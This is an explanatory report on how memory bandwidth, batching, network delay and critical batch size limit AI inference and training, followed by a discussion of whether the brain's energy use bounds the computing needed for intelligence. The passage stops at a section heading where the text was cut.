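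Suppose that one H100 runs a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each. To produce a token, it must read every weight once and do two operations with it:

- reading: 70 × 10^9 / (3.35 × 10^12) = 21 milliseconds
- arithmetic: 140 × 10^9 / (2 × 10^15) = 0.07 milliseconds

The chip can read and compute at the same time, so each token takes 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are busy for 0.3% of that time. The user gets 48 tokens per second, and ten times as many FLOP/s would not speed up generation.

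Reading a prompt is different because the model can process all the prompt's tokens together and use each weight many times. The survey finds that arithmetic limits this stage and that most of the inefficiency comes from generating the answer.

### How large should a batch be?

An operator can get the same reuse by processing many users' requests in one batch. The times for the 70-billion-weight model on one H100 are as follows.

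| Batch size | Reading | Arithmetic | Tokens/s per user | Tokens/s in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 ms | 0.07 ms | 48 | 48 |
| 30 | 21 ms | 2.1 ms | 48 | 1,400 |
| 300 | 21 ms | 21 ms | 48 | 14,300 |
| 600 | 21 ms | 42 ms | 24 | 14,300 |

Up to about 300 requests, the extra tokens take no extra time. Beyond that, each user waits longer and the chip produces no more in total. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the best batch size as

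bytes per weight × peak FLOP/s / (2 × memory bandwidth).

This comes to 299 requests for the H100 at 8 bits and about 460 for Rubin. An operator with more requests than this is better off starting a second copy of the model.

Long conversations make batching less useful. A model keeps a cache of intermediate values for the whole conversation and reads it for every new token. Users in a batch share the model's weights but not their caches. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, calculate that Meta's Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion weights, needs 15.75 GB of cache for one user with 64,000 tokens of text. With 32 such users, the caches take up 504 of the 881 GB of memory required. Davies and colleagues put the arithmetic intensity of a 32-user batch at about 42 operations per byte, while the chip they assumed could do about 560.

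Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches too. Each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. One request reads few weights, but the requests in a batch need different experts. If each token uses a random 1 in 32 of the experts, a batch of 32 reads 1 − (31/32)^32, or 64%, of them, and a batch of 128 reads 98%. Each expert processes about 1/32 of the batch, so the operator needs about 9,600 requests per batch, instead of 300, to keep an H100's arithmetic units busy at 8 bits.

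*Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites a test by Zhuang and colleagues in which going from 8 to 48 simultaneous requests cut the cost per token by a factor of 2.6. It would have fallen by a factor of 6 if the 48 requests had shared the same total cost as the 8.

### Dividing a training run among GPUs

Training uses batches of millions of tokens, so it reuses each weight many times. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) estimates the size of the matrix multiplications that each GPU did when training Falcon-180B, a model with 180 billion weights. Those estimates imply that each GPU did about 1,400 FLOP per byte, nine times what an A100 needs to stay busy.

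That run used 4,096 GPUs. Developers have four ways to divide the work:

- In data parallelism, groups of GPUs process different tokens. They then combine their gradients, which specify how each weight should change, before they update the weights.
- In pipeline parallelism, different GPUs hold different layers and pass their results along.
- In tensor parallelism, several GPUs each hold part of the same weight matrix and combine their results after almost every multiplication.
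- In expert parallelism, different GPUs hold different experts.

Larger training runs have to divide the work more finely among GPUs. By the Chinchilla rule, the usual guide to balancing model size and data for a given amount of computing, a model with N weights should train on about 20N tokens. Training takes 6 FLOP per weight per token, so the total is 6 × N × 20N = 120N², and a model with ten times the weights takes a hundred times the computing. If the batch size stays the same, the run has ten times as many steps, each with ten times the work. Finishing in the same three months takes a hundred times as many GPUs, so each GPU does only a tenth as much work per step.

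The roofline model also applies to the network between GPUs. Suppose a node of eight H100s holds a block of d by d weights from each of a layer's two matrices. For each token, the node does 6d² multiply-and-adds and receives about 8d numbers from other nodes, or 0.75d multiply-and-adds per number. It can do 3.96 × 10^15 multiply-and-adds a second but can receive only 2 × 10^11 numbers a second, a ratio of 19,800. So d must be at least 19,800/0.75 = 26,400 to keep the node busy. Falcon-180B's large weight matrices are 12,288 by 49,152. Each has fewer entries than one block of the minimum size, so dividing it between nodes would leave the GPUs waiting for data.

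Pipelines also require developers to split the batch into small portions, because if the whole batch went through the layers together, only one group of GPUs would be working at a time. A pipeline with 100 stages needs about 200 portions to keep every stage busy. A batch of 4 million tokens would then have about 20,000 tokens per portion, which data parallelism divides further.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote a simulator that searches for the best combination of these methods. They defined the limit of efficient scaling as the point where utilization falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. For a three-month run on H100s, the limit was about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, which would take 2.5 million H100s even at their peak 16-bit rate. The limit for the older A100 was slightly higher, at 3 × 10^28 FLOP, because arithmetic speed increased more than bandwidth from the A100 to the H100. Both figures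 assume that GPUs never fail.

### The latency wall

Past that point, a developer can still train larger models by adding GPUs, but the GPUs will be idle more of the time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that delay eventually makes further GPUs useless.

1. A model with 100 layers and two multiplications per layer does 200 multiplications in sequence to process a batch, and 200 more on the way back to calculate the gradients. The next training step can't begin until this one has updated the weights.
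2. Each multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, however many GPUs share it. About half of this is the time a GPU needs for even a tiny multiplication, which they measured on an A100. The rest is for combining results over the network. A training step therefore takes at least 400 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds.
3. Three months is 7.9 million seconds, enough for 2.2 billion steps.
4. With 4 million tokens in each batch, the run can process at most 8.8 × 10^15 tokens.
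5. By the Chinchilla rule, that is enough for a model with 4.4 × 10^14 weights. Training it takes 120N², or about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

At this "latency wall," the GPUs would be idle nearly all the time. Even with unlimited bandwidth, delay would start to reduce utilization at about a ninth of this size, because the schedules that keep every GPU busy take longer per step.

Current runs are far from having this problem. One of Falcon-180B's multiplications takes about a millisecond on an A100, more than a hundred times as long as the 9 microseconds.

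### What would move these limits?

The size of the largest possible run is proportional to

(batch size × length of run / (number of layers × delay))².

A run could be four times as large if its batch size or length doubled, or if the number of layers or the delay halved.

The point where utilization falls also depends on bandwidth. The table gives Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's results for three-month runs on H100s, except for the result using Zhang and colleagues' rule, which comes from Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. NVLink is NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs in the same node.

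| Assumption | Utilization falls at (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 × 10^28 |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10^29 |
| NVLink speed between all GPUs | 4 × 10^29 |
| Both of these | 5 × 10^31 |
| Batch size grows as Zhang and colleagues found | 3 × 10^30 |
| Batch size grows as DeepSeek found | 3 × 10^33 |

Better hardware will probably not reduce delay enough. A tenfold cut would bring delay to within a few times that of an ordinary memory access, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that technology like today's could cut it further. According to Epoch AI, delay has also improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of GPU performance.

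Batch size matters most, and statistics limit how large a batch is useful. The gradient calculated from a batch is an estimate, which becomes more accurate as the batch grows. Once the estimate is good enough, more tokens add little. McCandlish and colleagues conjectured in 2018 that a step with batch size b makes a fraction 1/(1 + b₀/b) of the progress that an unlimited batch would make. A step at the critical batch size, b₀, therefore makes half the maximum progress. A batch four times as large requires four times the work but makes 80% of the maximum progress, or 1.6 times as much.

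The critical batch size grows as a model improves, because the remaining errors are subtler and finding a direction that reduces them takes more examples. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph inferred from this that it grows with the sixth root of training compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek had found that it grows roughly with the cube root, though many of DeepSeek's models trained on more tokens than the Chinchilla rule recommends, which may have affected the result.

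Zhang and colleagues later estimated, in 2024, that the critical batch size is 17.75 × D^0.47 for a dataset of D tokens. For the 8.8 × 10^15 tokens at the latency wall, this gives about 550 million tokens per batch, over a hundred times the 4 million used in the latency wall calculation. If the number of layers still grew as in past models, the wall would move to about 3 × 10^34 FLOP. That run would use batches of 3 billion tokens, so this result applies the formula far beyond the scale of any training run so far. Still, it shows that the wall's position depends much more on how learning works than on network speed.

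Models with fewer, wider layers would help too, since GPUs can share the work of a wide layer but must go through the layers in order. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph inferred from the Chinchilla models that the number of layers grows with about the fourth root of the number of weights. The Chinchilla researchers did not test whether this growth rate is best, and there is little other research on the question. In another report, Epoch AI cites experiments in which removing up to half the middle layers of a trained model did little harm. Models trained with fewer layers from the start might not do as well.

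Developers often train a smaller model on more tokens than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run. The number of tokens at the wall stays the same, so a model trained on 200 tokens per weight instead of 20 would reach it with a tenth of the weights and a tenth of the compute.

### How close are the runs of 2026?

xAI's Grok 4 had the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. That is ten times the largest run known when Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote. Utilization would fall at 40 times the size of Grok 4's run, and the latency wall is at about 40,000 times its size.

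Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, training runs would grow 40-fold within 2.3 years of Grok 4's release in July 2025, by late 2027. But Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that additions of AI computing capacity are growing only about 2.5-fold a year. If training runs grew no faster than that, the 40-fold increase would take four years, until mid-2029.

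Plans for data centres roughly fit the earlier date. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be capable of over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. At about 2 × 10^25 FLOP per run, the site could do 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP in three months, just short of the training run size at which utilization would fall with H100s. The site's newer chips will have a different threshold, because faster arithmetic lowers it and fast links between more GPUs raise it.

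Developers have also been training for longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. The limit on training compute is four times as high for a six-month run as for a three-month run. Few developers would want to train for much longer than six months, because the model might be outdated by the time it was finished.

Epoch AI's other estimate of the latency wall used quite different assumptions and got a similar answer. It started with a batch of 60 million tokens, a figure rumoured for GPT-4, increased the batch with the size of the model, and allowed up to nine months for training. But it also assumed a delay of 290 to 440 microseconds per layer in each step, compared with 36 in the calculation above, because combining results across many nodes takes several stages. It put the wall between 3 × 10^30 and 1 × 10^32 FLOP. Epoch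 AI expected electricity to limit training first, followed by the supply of chips, and thought that runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030.

**Training across several sites** gives a developer access to more electricity, and the distance between sites need not slow training much. A run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP would train a model with 13 trillion weights. With batches of 4 million tokens, each step could take at most 0.12 seconds. A signal's round trip through 1,000 km of optical fibre would take up 0.01 seconds of that, and sending the gradients at 16 bits per weight would take another 0.05 seconds over a link of 4 petabits a second, the low end of Epoch AI's range for 2030. With batches of 60 million tokens, each step could take up to 1.8 seconds, so both delays would be minor. Epoch AI estimated that links of 4 to 20 petabits a second would support runs of 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31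 FLOP, more than the power supply is likely to allow.

**Reinforcement learning** also proceeds in sequence, but each step takes longer. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. If an attempt takes 50,000 tokens and the model writes 100 tokens a second, each round takes at least 500 seconds. Only about 16,000 rounds can then run one after another in three months, compared with the 2.2 billion steps at the latency wall. More GPUs allow more attempts per round but don't shorten each attempt. Developers can overlap rounds by letting some attempts use slightly outdated weights, though learning may suffer if the weights are too old. Writing the attempts also uses the arithmetic units inefficiently unless the batches are large. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model covers only training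 on existing text, so its limits are probably too generous for reinforcement learning.

### How fast can a single chain of thought run?

A language model chooses each token in light of all those before it, so a chain of thought runs no faster than the model can produce tokens one after another. Dividing the model among several GPUs lets them read the weights in parallel, but they have to exchange results several times in every layer. Erdil's simplest formula for the time per token on n GPUs is

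layers × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√n − 1) + (bytes of weights) / (n × memory bandwidth).

The first term is the time for four exchanges per layer, each of which takes longer with more GPUs. The second is the time to read the weights. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per weight, so with the H100's bandwidth the formula gives these results.

| GPUs | Exchanging results | Reading weights | Tokens per second |
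|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 ms | 21.2 ms | 47 |
| 8 | 1.2 ms | 5.3 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 5.8 ms | 0.4 ms | 162 |

Speed peaks at about 235 tokens per second with 26 GPUs, and adding more GPUs makes the model slower. At the optimum for a large model, halving the delay of each exchange raises the speed by about 60%, while doubling the memory bandwidth raises it by about 26%.

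Erdil also derived a rule of thumb that the shortest time per token grows with the square root of the number of weights. Google's published results for its PaLM models fit this rule well. The shortest times per token for the models with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds. Based on the smallest model's time, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the two larger ones.

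Davies and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, calculated a much higher ceiling of up to 776 tokens per second for Llama 3 405B on 128 GPUs of roughly the Blackwell generation. Erdil's fuller model gives 122 tokens per second for Llama 3 405B on H100s. Memory bandwidth explains little of the gap. Davies and colleagues assumed that 128 chips can combine their results in 1.5 microseconds, a figure based on specialised hardware. Erdil used at least 6.8 microseconds, based on NVIDIA's communication software, plus about 4 microseconds to start each calculation. Erdil's figures are closer to what an operator could achieve with standard tools in 2025, while those of Davies and colleagues are closer to what a redesigned system could achieve.

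Even at their upper limit, a model could generate little more than a few thousand tokens per second. Llama 3 405B has 126 layers, and they assumed three exchanges in each, or 378 per token. Generating 10,000 tokens per second would allow 100 microseconds per token, so each exchange could last at most 0.26 microseconds, and that would leave no time for reading weights. They concluded that future memory and wafer-sized chips could reach 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second with long texts, but that 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter texts or ways to produce several tokens at once.

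Speculative decoding is one such way, and operators already use it. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. This takes little longer than producing one token because the arithmetic units would otherwise be mostly idle. The large model keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects and replaces that one. If each guess has an 80% chance of being accepted, five guesses yield 3.4 tokens per pass on average, and more guesses can never raise the average above five. With a suitable rule for accepting guesses, the text has exactly the same probability distribution as if the large model had written it alone. Erdil calculates that speculative decoding roughly doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at the same cost.

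### The fastest services of 2026

OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (August 2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras's wafer-sized chips at up to 750 tokens per second, as much as 14 times the standard speed. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), a Cerebras article, puts this at 11 times the speed of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Smaller models run faster. Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* reports over 1,000 tokens per second for a small OpenAI coding model, and Cerebras (2026) reports more than 4,400 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on its new CS-4 system.

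Cerebras's own figures show that memory bandwidth can't be the main limit on its speed with GPT-OSS-120B, though the company calls bandwidth the determining factor in speed. At 4,400 tokens per second, each token takes 227 microseconds. A CS-4 wafer holds 44 GB and can read 43.2 × 10^15 bytes a second, so it can read its whole memory in about 1 microsecond. If each of the model's 36 layers occupied its own part of the wafer and ran one after another, reading would take at most about 37 microseconds. Most of the time must go to something else, such as moving results between cores or serving other users.

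Spreading a model over more chips to make it fit can slow it down. *FLINT* (2026) finds that this adds communication and waiting, mostly because experts that get fewer tokens must wait for those that get more.

### One fast thinker or many copies?

The same hardware can run one chain of thought quickly or many slowly. In Davies and colleagues' model, 128 GPUs can run DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion weights, at 661 tokens per second for a single user. If each user has 4,000 tokens of text, about 88,000 users fit in memory at once, each running one chain of thought. The system then produces 1.5 million tokens per second in total, but only 17 per user. With 128,000 tokens of text per user, each user's cache is larger, and only about 2,700 users fit.

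Running a model slightly below its highest speed can sometimes use far less energy per token. For Llama 3 70B, Davies and colleagues found that reducing each user's speed from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second raised the number of tokens per joule nearly 30-fold.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Growth in computing capacity alone underestimates the gain because memory and the links between chips also improved. Stewart's (2026) upper estimate in *The Epoch Brief* is that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models.

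Running many copies of a model can't speed up a single line of reasoning. A chain of a million tokens takes 16 hours at 17 tokens per second and 25 minutes at 661, whether or not 88,000 other copies are running. Copies help with work that divides into parts, such as testing many designs or trying many approaches to a proof. If a tenth of a project must be done in sequence, even unlimited copies can finish it at most ten times as fast as one copy. Going beyond that limit requires speeding up the sequential part, through shorter delays, models with fewer layers, or better guesses about the next tokens.

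## Does the brain's energy use show how much computing intelligence needs?

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which is enough to erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Converting this into FLOP/s takes a further assumption, and the resulting amount of computing would probably be enough for intelligence but may be far more than an AI needs. Most of the brain's energy goes into maintaining cells and sending signals. For many tasks, existing AI systems are now better evidence of how much computing is enough.

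### The limit method

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, summarised an investigation into how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task that a human brain can do. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote the full report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. One of his four approaches, the limit method, runs as follows:

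1. The brain uses about 20 watts.
2. It works at about 310 K, where erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2, or 3 × 10^-21 joules.
3. It can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second.
4. One FLOP is enough to replace whatever the brain does for each bit it erases.
5. So 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain.

Carlsmith put the chance that matching the brain's abilities would require more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software, which might be very hard to create.

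His lower figures come mainly from another method, which adds up the work of the brain's parts. The brain has about 10^11 neurons (nerve cells), joined by 10^14 to 10^15 connections called synapses. Each neuron fires an electrical pulse, or spike, about 0.1 to 1 times a second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP each time a spike reaches a synapse gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He gave less weight to the two remaining methods. One scales up from artificial systems that do the job of one part of the brain, and the other compares how much data brains and computers can move.

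*Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) used an earlier version of the limit calculation and got a maximum of 1.6 × 10^22 operations a second. It gave the Landauer limit at body temperature as 1.3 × 10^-21 joules, which is the result of using the base-10 logarithm of 2 instead of the natural logarithm. With the correct value, its maximum matches Carlsmith's.

### Does the cap on erasures hold?

The power figure is reliable, since most estimates lie between 10 and 20 watts. The temperature is reliable too. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, explained that the brain has to release its heat into the skull and blood, so cold air outside the body doesn't lower the limit.

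David Wolpert, who studies the thermodynamics of computation at the Santa Fe Institute, said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020) that applying the limit rigorously to a living brain would take a large research project. The limit concerns decreases in entropy, but the brain's total entropy hardly changes as it constantly takes in new information and runs many computations at once. Wolpert still accepted the calculation as a rough upper bound on erasures. It works for a simplified brain that does one computation after another, with new input restoring the entropy each time.

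Michael Frank, the reversible-computing researcher, also found the cap on erasures reasonable when he spoke to Open Philanthropy, but he noted that it might miss some processes. Some chemical reactions in cells, which run close to equilibrium, and the slow changes involved in learning might do useful work while losing less than kT per operation. Nobody has evidence either way on whether such processes matter to thinking. Frank guessed that they would have only a small effect on the work of simulating a brain.

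Wolpert and Riedel both expected the brain to do far less computing than the cap allows. Wolpert reasoned that a neuron uses complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon, the fibre that carries its spikes. Riedel noted that the nerves that make a leg kick use much more energy than the limit requires for the few bits that specify the movement. He also noted that most of what happens in a brain, such as cell maintenance, produces entropy without computing anything. Frank's description of nerve signals supports their view, because the signals depend on diffusion, which wastes energy, whereas a reversible circuit can use inertia to carry a signal with little loss.

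Biology isn't always so wasteful. Wolpert found that ribosomes, which build proteins, come within about a factor of 100 of the Landauer limit. He expected neurons to be much less efficient, but said he didn't know.

In *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, Ma and Guo (2025) calculate that the brain does 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s and is 79% efficient relative to the Landauer limit. They assume that each FLOP erases 128 bits, which would take 2.4 watts in total at the limit, and compare this with 3 watts for the brain's computing and communication. But they extrapolated the FLOP/s figure, a theoretical maximum, from simulations of small networks, so the 79% is a model result, not a measurement. The efficiency would halve if each FLOP erased 64 bits.

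*Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) applies the Landauer limit to the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. At that limit, the 3.66 watts available for spiking would be enough for 1.2 × 10^21 logical operations a second. Like Carlsmith's figure, this is a ceiling and not an estimate of what the cortex does.

### From erased bits to FLOP

If the brain did ordinary digital arithmetic, allowing one FLOP per erased bit would be generous. An 8-bit operation has to erase at least 8 bits, and the full Open Philanthropy report cites an estimate that the most efficient current multiplier designs erase 512. At 512 bits per operation, the brain's 20 watts would be enough for at most about 10^19 operations a second.

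But nobody has shown that the brain works this way, and the number of bits a computation erases doesn't determine how many steps it takes. Multiplying two prime numbers and factoring their product are both one-to-one, so in principle neither loses any information, yet factoring can take an enormous number of steps. A brain that worked reversibly could do far more computing than we would estimate from the bits it erases. Carlsmith compares the problem to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs from the amount of mortar in an old one, which works only if the old bridge is made of brick.

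Riedel thought it very unlikely that replacing the brain's work would take more than one FLOP per erased bit, because brains have to discard so much information. For example, the brain has to reduce the trillions of photons that reach the eye from a flying rock to a decision to dodge left or right. Human-written software also erases bits constantly. The physicist Jared Kaplan told Carlsmith that he expected about one erasure per operation in computing systems generally. But Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, noted that if evolution had found useful reversible mechanisms, brains might have relied on them from the start.

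The experts also disagreed about whether reversible computing can avoid erasures. Wolpert argued that reusing a reversible computer requires erasing everything it stored, which cancels the savings. Riedel replied that the input and output are usually tiny compared with the intermediate results. Bennett's method supports Riedel, because it clears the intermediate results by running the computation backwards instead of erasing them. So the erasure cap can't be a strict cap on computing.

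A better argument starts from ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. Each molecule releases about 25 kT, so a brain running on 20 watts can use at most 2 × 10^20 of them a second. Christiano was very confident that the brain would need at least ten to do the equivalent of one FLOP, which gives a maximum of 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Carlsmith found arguments of this kind the most persuasive, but acknowledged that they hardly use the Landauer limit. The case that 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is enough therefore depends mostly on judgements about biology.

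The experts also differed on how much the cap could establish. Wolpert saw it as a serious challenge to claims that replicating the brain's computation takes much more than 10^22 FLOP/s. Riedel thought it very reasonable to infer that 10^22 FLOP/s would be enough, as long as a digital computer can simulate the brain's computing without much extra work. Frank was reluctant to draw conclusions beyond the cap on erasures, and suggested counting logic-gate operations instead of FLOP.

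None of this sets a minimum for AI, since a different method might need far less computing. The cap also doesn't apply to every simulation of a brain. *Energetics of the brain and AI* considers a detailed electrical model that needs 1.2 million FLOP/s for each synapse, or about 10^21 FLOP/s in total. At 8 bits per FLOP, this simulation would erase slightly more bits than the brain can. Wolpert similarly argued that chemistry does some things directly that a silicon chip can imitate only with a lot of arithmetic.

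### Where the brain's energy goes

*An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (Attwell and Laughlin, 2001) estimates how much energy each part of signalling uses in rodents. A neuron signals by letting ions (charged atoms) flow through its membrane, then uses ATP to pump them back. Based on estimates of these flows, the paper attributes 47% of the signalling energy to spikes, 34% to the currents that spikes cause in receiving neurons, and 13% to keeping cells ready to fire. The total is 3.3 × 10^9 ATP molecules per neuron per second at four spikes a second, according to BioNumbers' *Distribution of signaling-related ATP usage among different cellular mechanisms*.

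Later work reduced the estimated share of energy used for spikes. According to *Synapses*, the original figure was based on the squid's giant axon, which lets in more sodium than a mammal's axon needs. *The Energy Homeostasis Principle* gives revised shares of 22% for spikes, about 50% for currents in receiving neurons and 20% for keeping cells ready.

Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, scaled the rodent figures up to human neurons, which are larger, and got 2.4 × 10^9 ATP molecules per spike. Lennie then worked out how many spikes the human cortex can afford:

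- Measurements of glucose use imply that the cortex consumes 3.4 × 10^21 ATP molecules a minute.
- About half of this, 1.7 × 10^21, powers the pumps that move sodium and potassium.
- Keeping neurons and their supporting cells ready takes 1.3 × 10^21, which leaves 3.9 × 10^20 for spikes.
- Divided among 19 billion neurons, that is enough for 0.16 spikes per neuron per second.

Assumptions chosen to make each spike use little energy raised the rate only to 0.94. At a rate of 0.16, only about one neuron in 312 can fire strongly at any moment, even if all the others are silent.

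These figures also give the energy of a single synaptic event. In Lennie's budget, the currents that one spike causes in other neurons take 1.2 × 10^9 ATP molecules. The spike reaches 17,500 synapses, about half of which respond, so each response takes about 140,000 ATP molecules. That is 1.5 × 10^-14 joules, or about five million times the Landauer limit.

Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, divided the energy budget differently, separating the energy neurons use to combine their inputs from the energy they use to send the results elsewhere. Computation took 0.1 watts and communication 3.5 watts. Even for computation alone, they found that neurons use about 10^8 times the physical minimum energy per bit.

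The split depends on their definitions and data. An earlier version, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020), estimated that computation used 0.2 watts and communication just over 20 times as much. In both versions, communication uses much more energy than computation. Similarly, in chips, moving data often takes more energy than arithmetic.

The next table shows how the limit method's cap changes with the energy counted. The second row converts Lennie's figures to watts at 25 kT per ATP molecule, and the last two rows use Levy and Calvert's 2021 figures.

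| Energy counted | Watts | Most bits erased per second | Most 8-bit FLOP/s, at 512 erasures each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 20 | 7 × 10^21 | 1 × 10^19 |
| Spikes and their effects in the cortex | 0.8 | 3 × 10^20 | 5 × 10^17 |
| Cortical computation and communication | 3.6 | 1 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^18 |
| Cortical computation only | 0.1 | 3 × 10^19 | 7 × 10^16 |

Counting only the computing share lowers the cap 200-fold, and also assuming digital multipliers brings it within Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17. But the lower rows are weaker as caps because they leave out the rest of the brain and assume that no useful computing happens in the processes they exclude. Justifying that assumption requires knowing which processes compute, and a researcher who knew that would have little need for the limit method.

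A brain's power use is also a poor measure of how hard it is working. *The restless brain* reports that doing a task often raises the brain's energy use by less than 5%. A person's brain uses about 20 watts whether they are struggling with a proof or staring out of a window.

### Is a synaptic event worth one FLOP?

When a spike reaches a synapse, it may or may not release a chemical signal. If it does, the receiving neuron's voltage moves up or down by an amount that depends on the strength of the connection. A computer can imitate this with one multiplication and one addition, so many estimates treat a synaptic event as roughly one FLOP. Unlike a FLOP, which combines two numbers of a stated precision by an exact rule, a synaptic event is noisy, and its effect depends on its timing and on nearby activity. It may also change the strength of the connection.

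The exchange rate therefore depends on which of these details matter to thinking. If a model has to update every synapse each millisecond rather than only when a spike arrives, it needs 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. The full Open Philanthropy report also discusses a 2020 study in which Beniaguev and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the behaviour of a detailed model of one cortical neuron. The network needed about 10^10 FLOP/s, so modelling every neuron in the brain this way would take about 10^21 FLOP/s. A smaller network might have done nearly as well, and thinking may not require predicting each neuron so precisely.

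Counting parts can also greatly overestimate computing power. NVIDIA's V100 chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock rate of about 10^9 ticks a second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that it does 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, when it actually does about 10^14. Carlsmith thought that estimates based on the brain's details might be too high for the same reason, especially because large groups of neurons often vary together in only a few ways.

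The amount of computation that matches one joule of brain energy varies greatly from task to task, as arithmetic and vision show. A chip can multiply two ten-digit numbers in a single operation. If a person takes ten minutes to do it mentally, their brain uses 12,000 joules and fires trillions of spikes. People can recognise about ten images a second, which at the brain's 20 watts is 2 joules per image. An image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10^9 FLOP per image to reach roughly human accuracy on a standard test with 1,000 categories. Judged by the FLOP that a computer would need, the brain achieves about 5 × 10^8 FLOP/J when recognising images and less than 10^-4 FLOP/J when multiplying, a difference of more than a trillion times.

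The brain evolved to recognise food and predators, so vision is the fairer test of its ability. But the classifier's 10^9 FLOP is probably too low an estimate of the computing people do when they look at a scene. People also judge distances, notice what matters and cope with odd viewpoints that confuse classifiers. A program that locates several objects in an image can need 300 times as many FLOP. Carlsmith allowed for a 10- to 1,000-fold increase and scaled up from the visual cortex to the whole brain, which gave between 10^13 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. He admitted he had largely made up the scaling factors.

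### Measuring intelligence in bits per joule

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) proposes a measure that does not use FLOP. It divides what a system achieves, measured in bits, by the energy the system uses.

The first of their two measures, for learning, counts how many new bits about the structure of its environment a system has stored per joule. At room temperature, the Landauer limit sets a maximum of about 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule for a system that has to reuse its memory. The second, for control, counts how many different outcomes a system can reliably bring about. A robot that can put a box in any one of eight places has three bits of control. If this takes 6 joules, the robot achieves half a bit per joule.

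Two systems are comparable on these measures only if the researchers use the same test and the same conventions. Takahashi and Hayashi ask them to state:

- which energy they count, such as computing, sensors, movement and cooling
- what the system uses when it does nothing, and whether they subtract it
- how finely they distinguish outcomes, and how they estimate the number of bits
- how long the test lasts, and how the system is reset between rounds

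A figure for bits per joule can be meaningless if it leaves out some of the energy used. Suppose a system receives blank memory from outside. It can copy information into that memory slowly and reversibly, losing almost no energy, and so achieve as many bits per joule as one likes. This figure omits the energy used to blank the memory beforehand.

Their worked example compares two versions of Pythia, an open language model, with 410 million and 1 billion weights. The larger model predicts text better, saving about 0.45 bits per token, or 4.5 × 10^8 bits over a billion tokens of test text. They estimate that training it took 4.4 × 10^9 more joules, so the improvement is about 0.1 bits per joule. But the length of the test text is arbitrary, and ten billion tokens would have given 1 bit per joule for the same two models. The figure is therefore useful only for comparing models on the same test.

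Comparing a model with a brain would be much harder. A brain uses about 1.3 × 10^10 joules in its first 20 years, less than twice the estimate for training the larger Pythia model. A researcher would have to decide whether to count the energy used by the rest of the body, or by the evolution that shaped the brain. The researcher would also need to measure, in bits, how much a person has learned about the world. Takahashi and Hayashi present their measures as a way to report efficiency, and don't claim they are a universal score for intelligence.

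### What existing AI systems show

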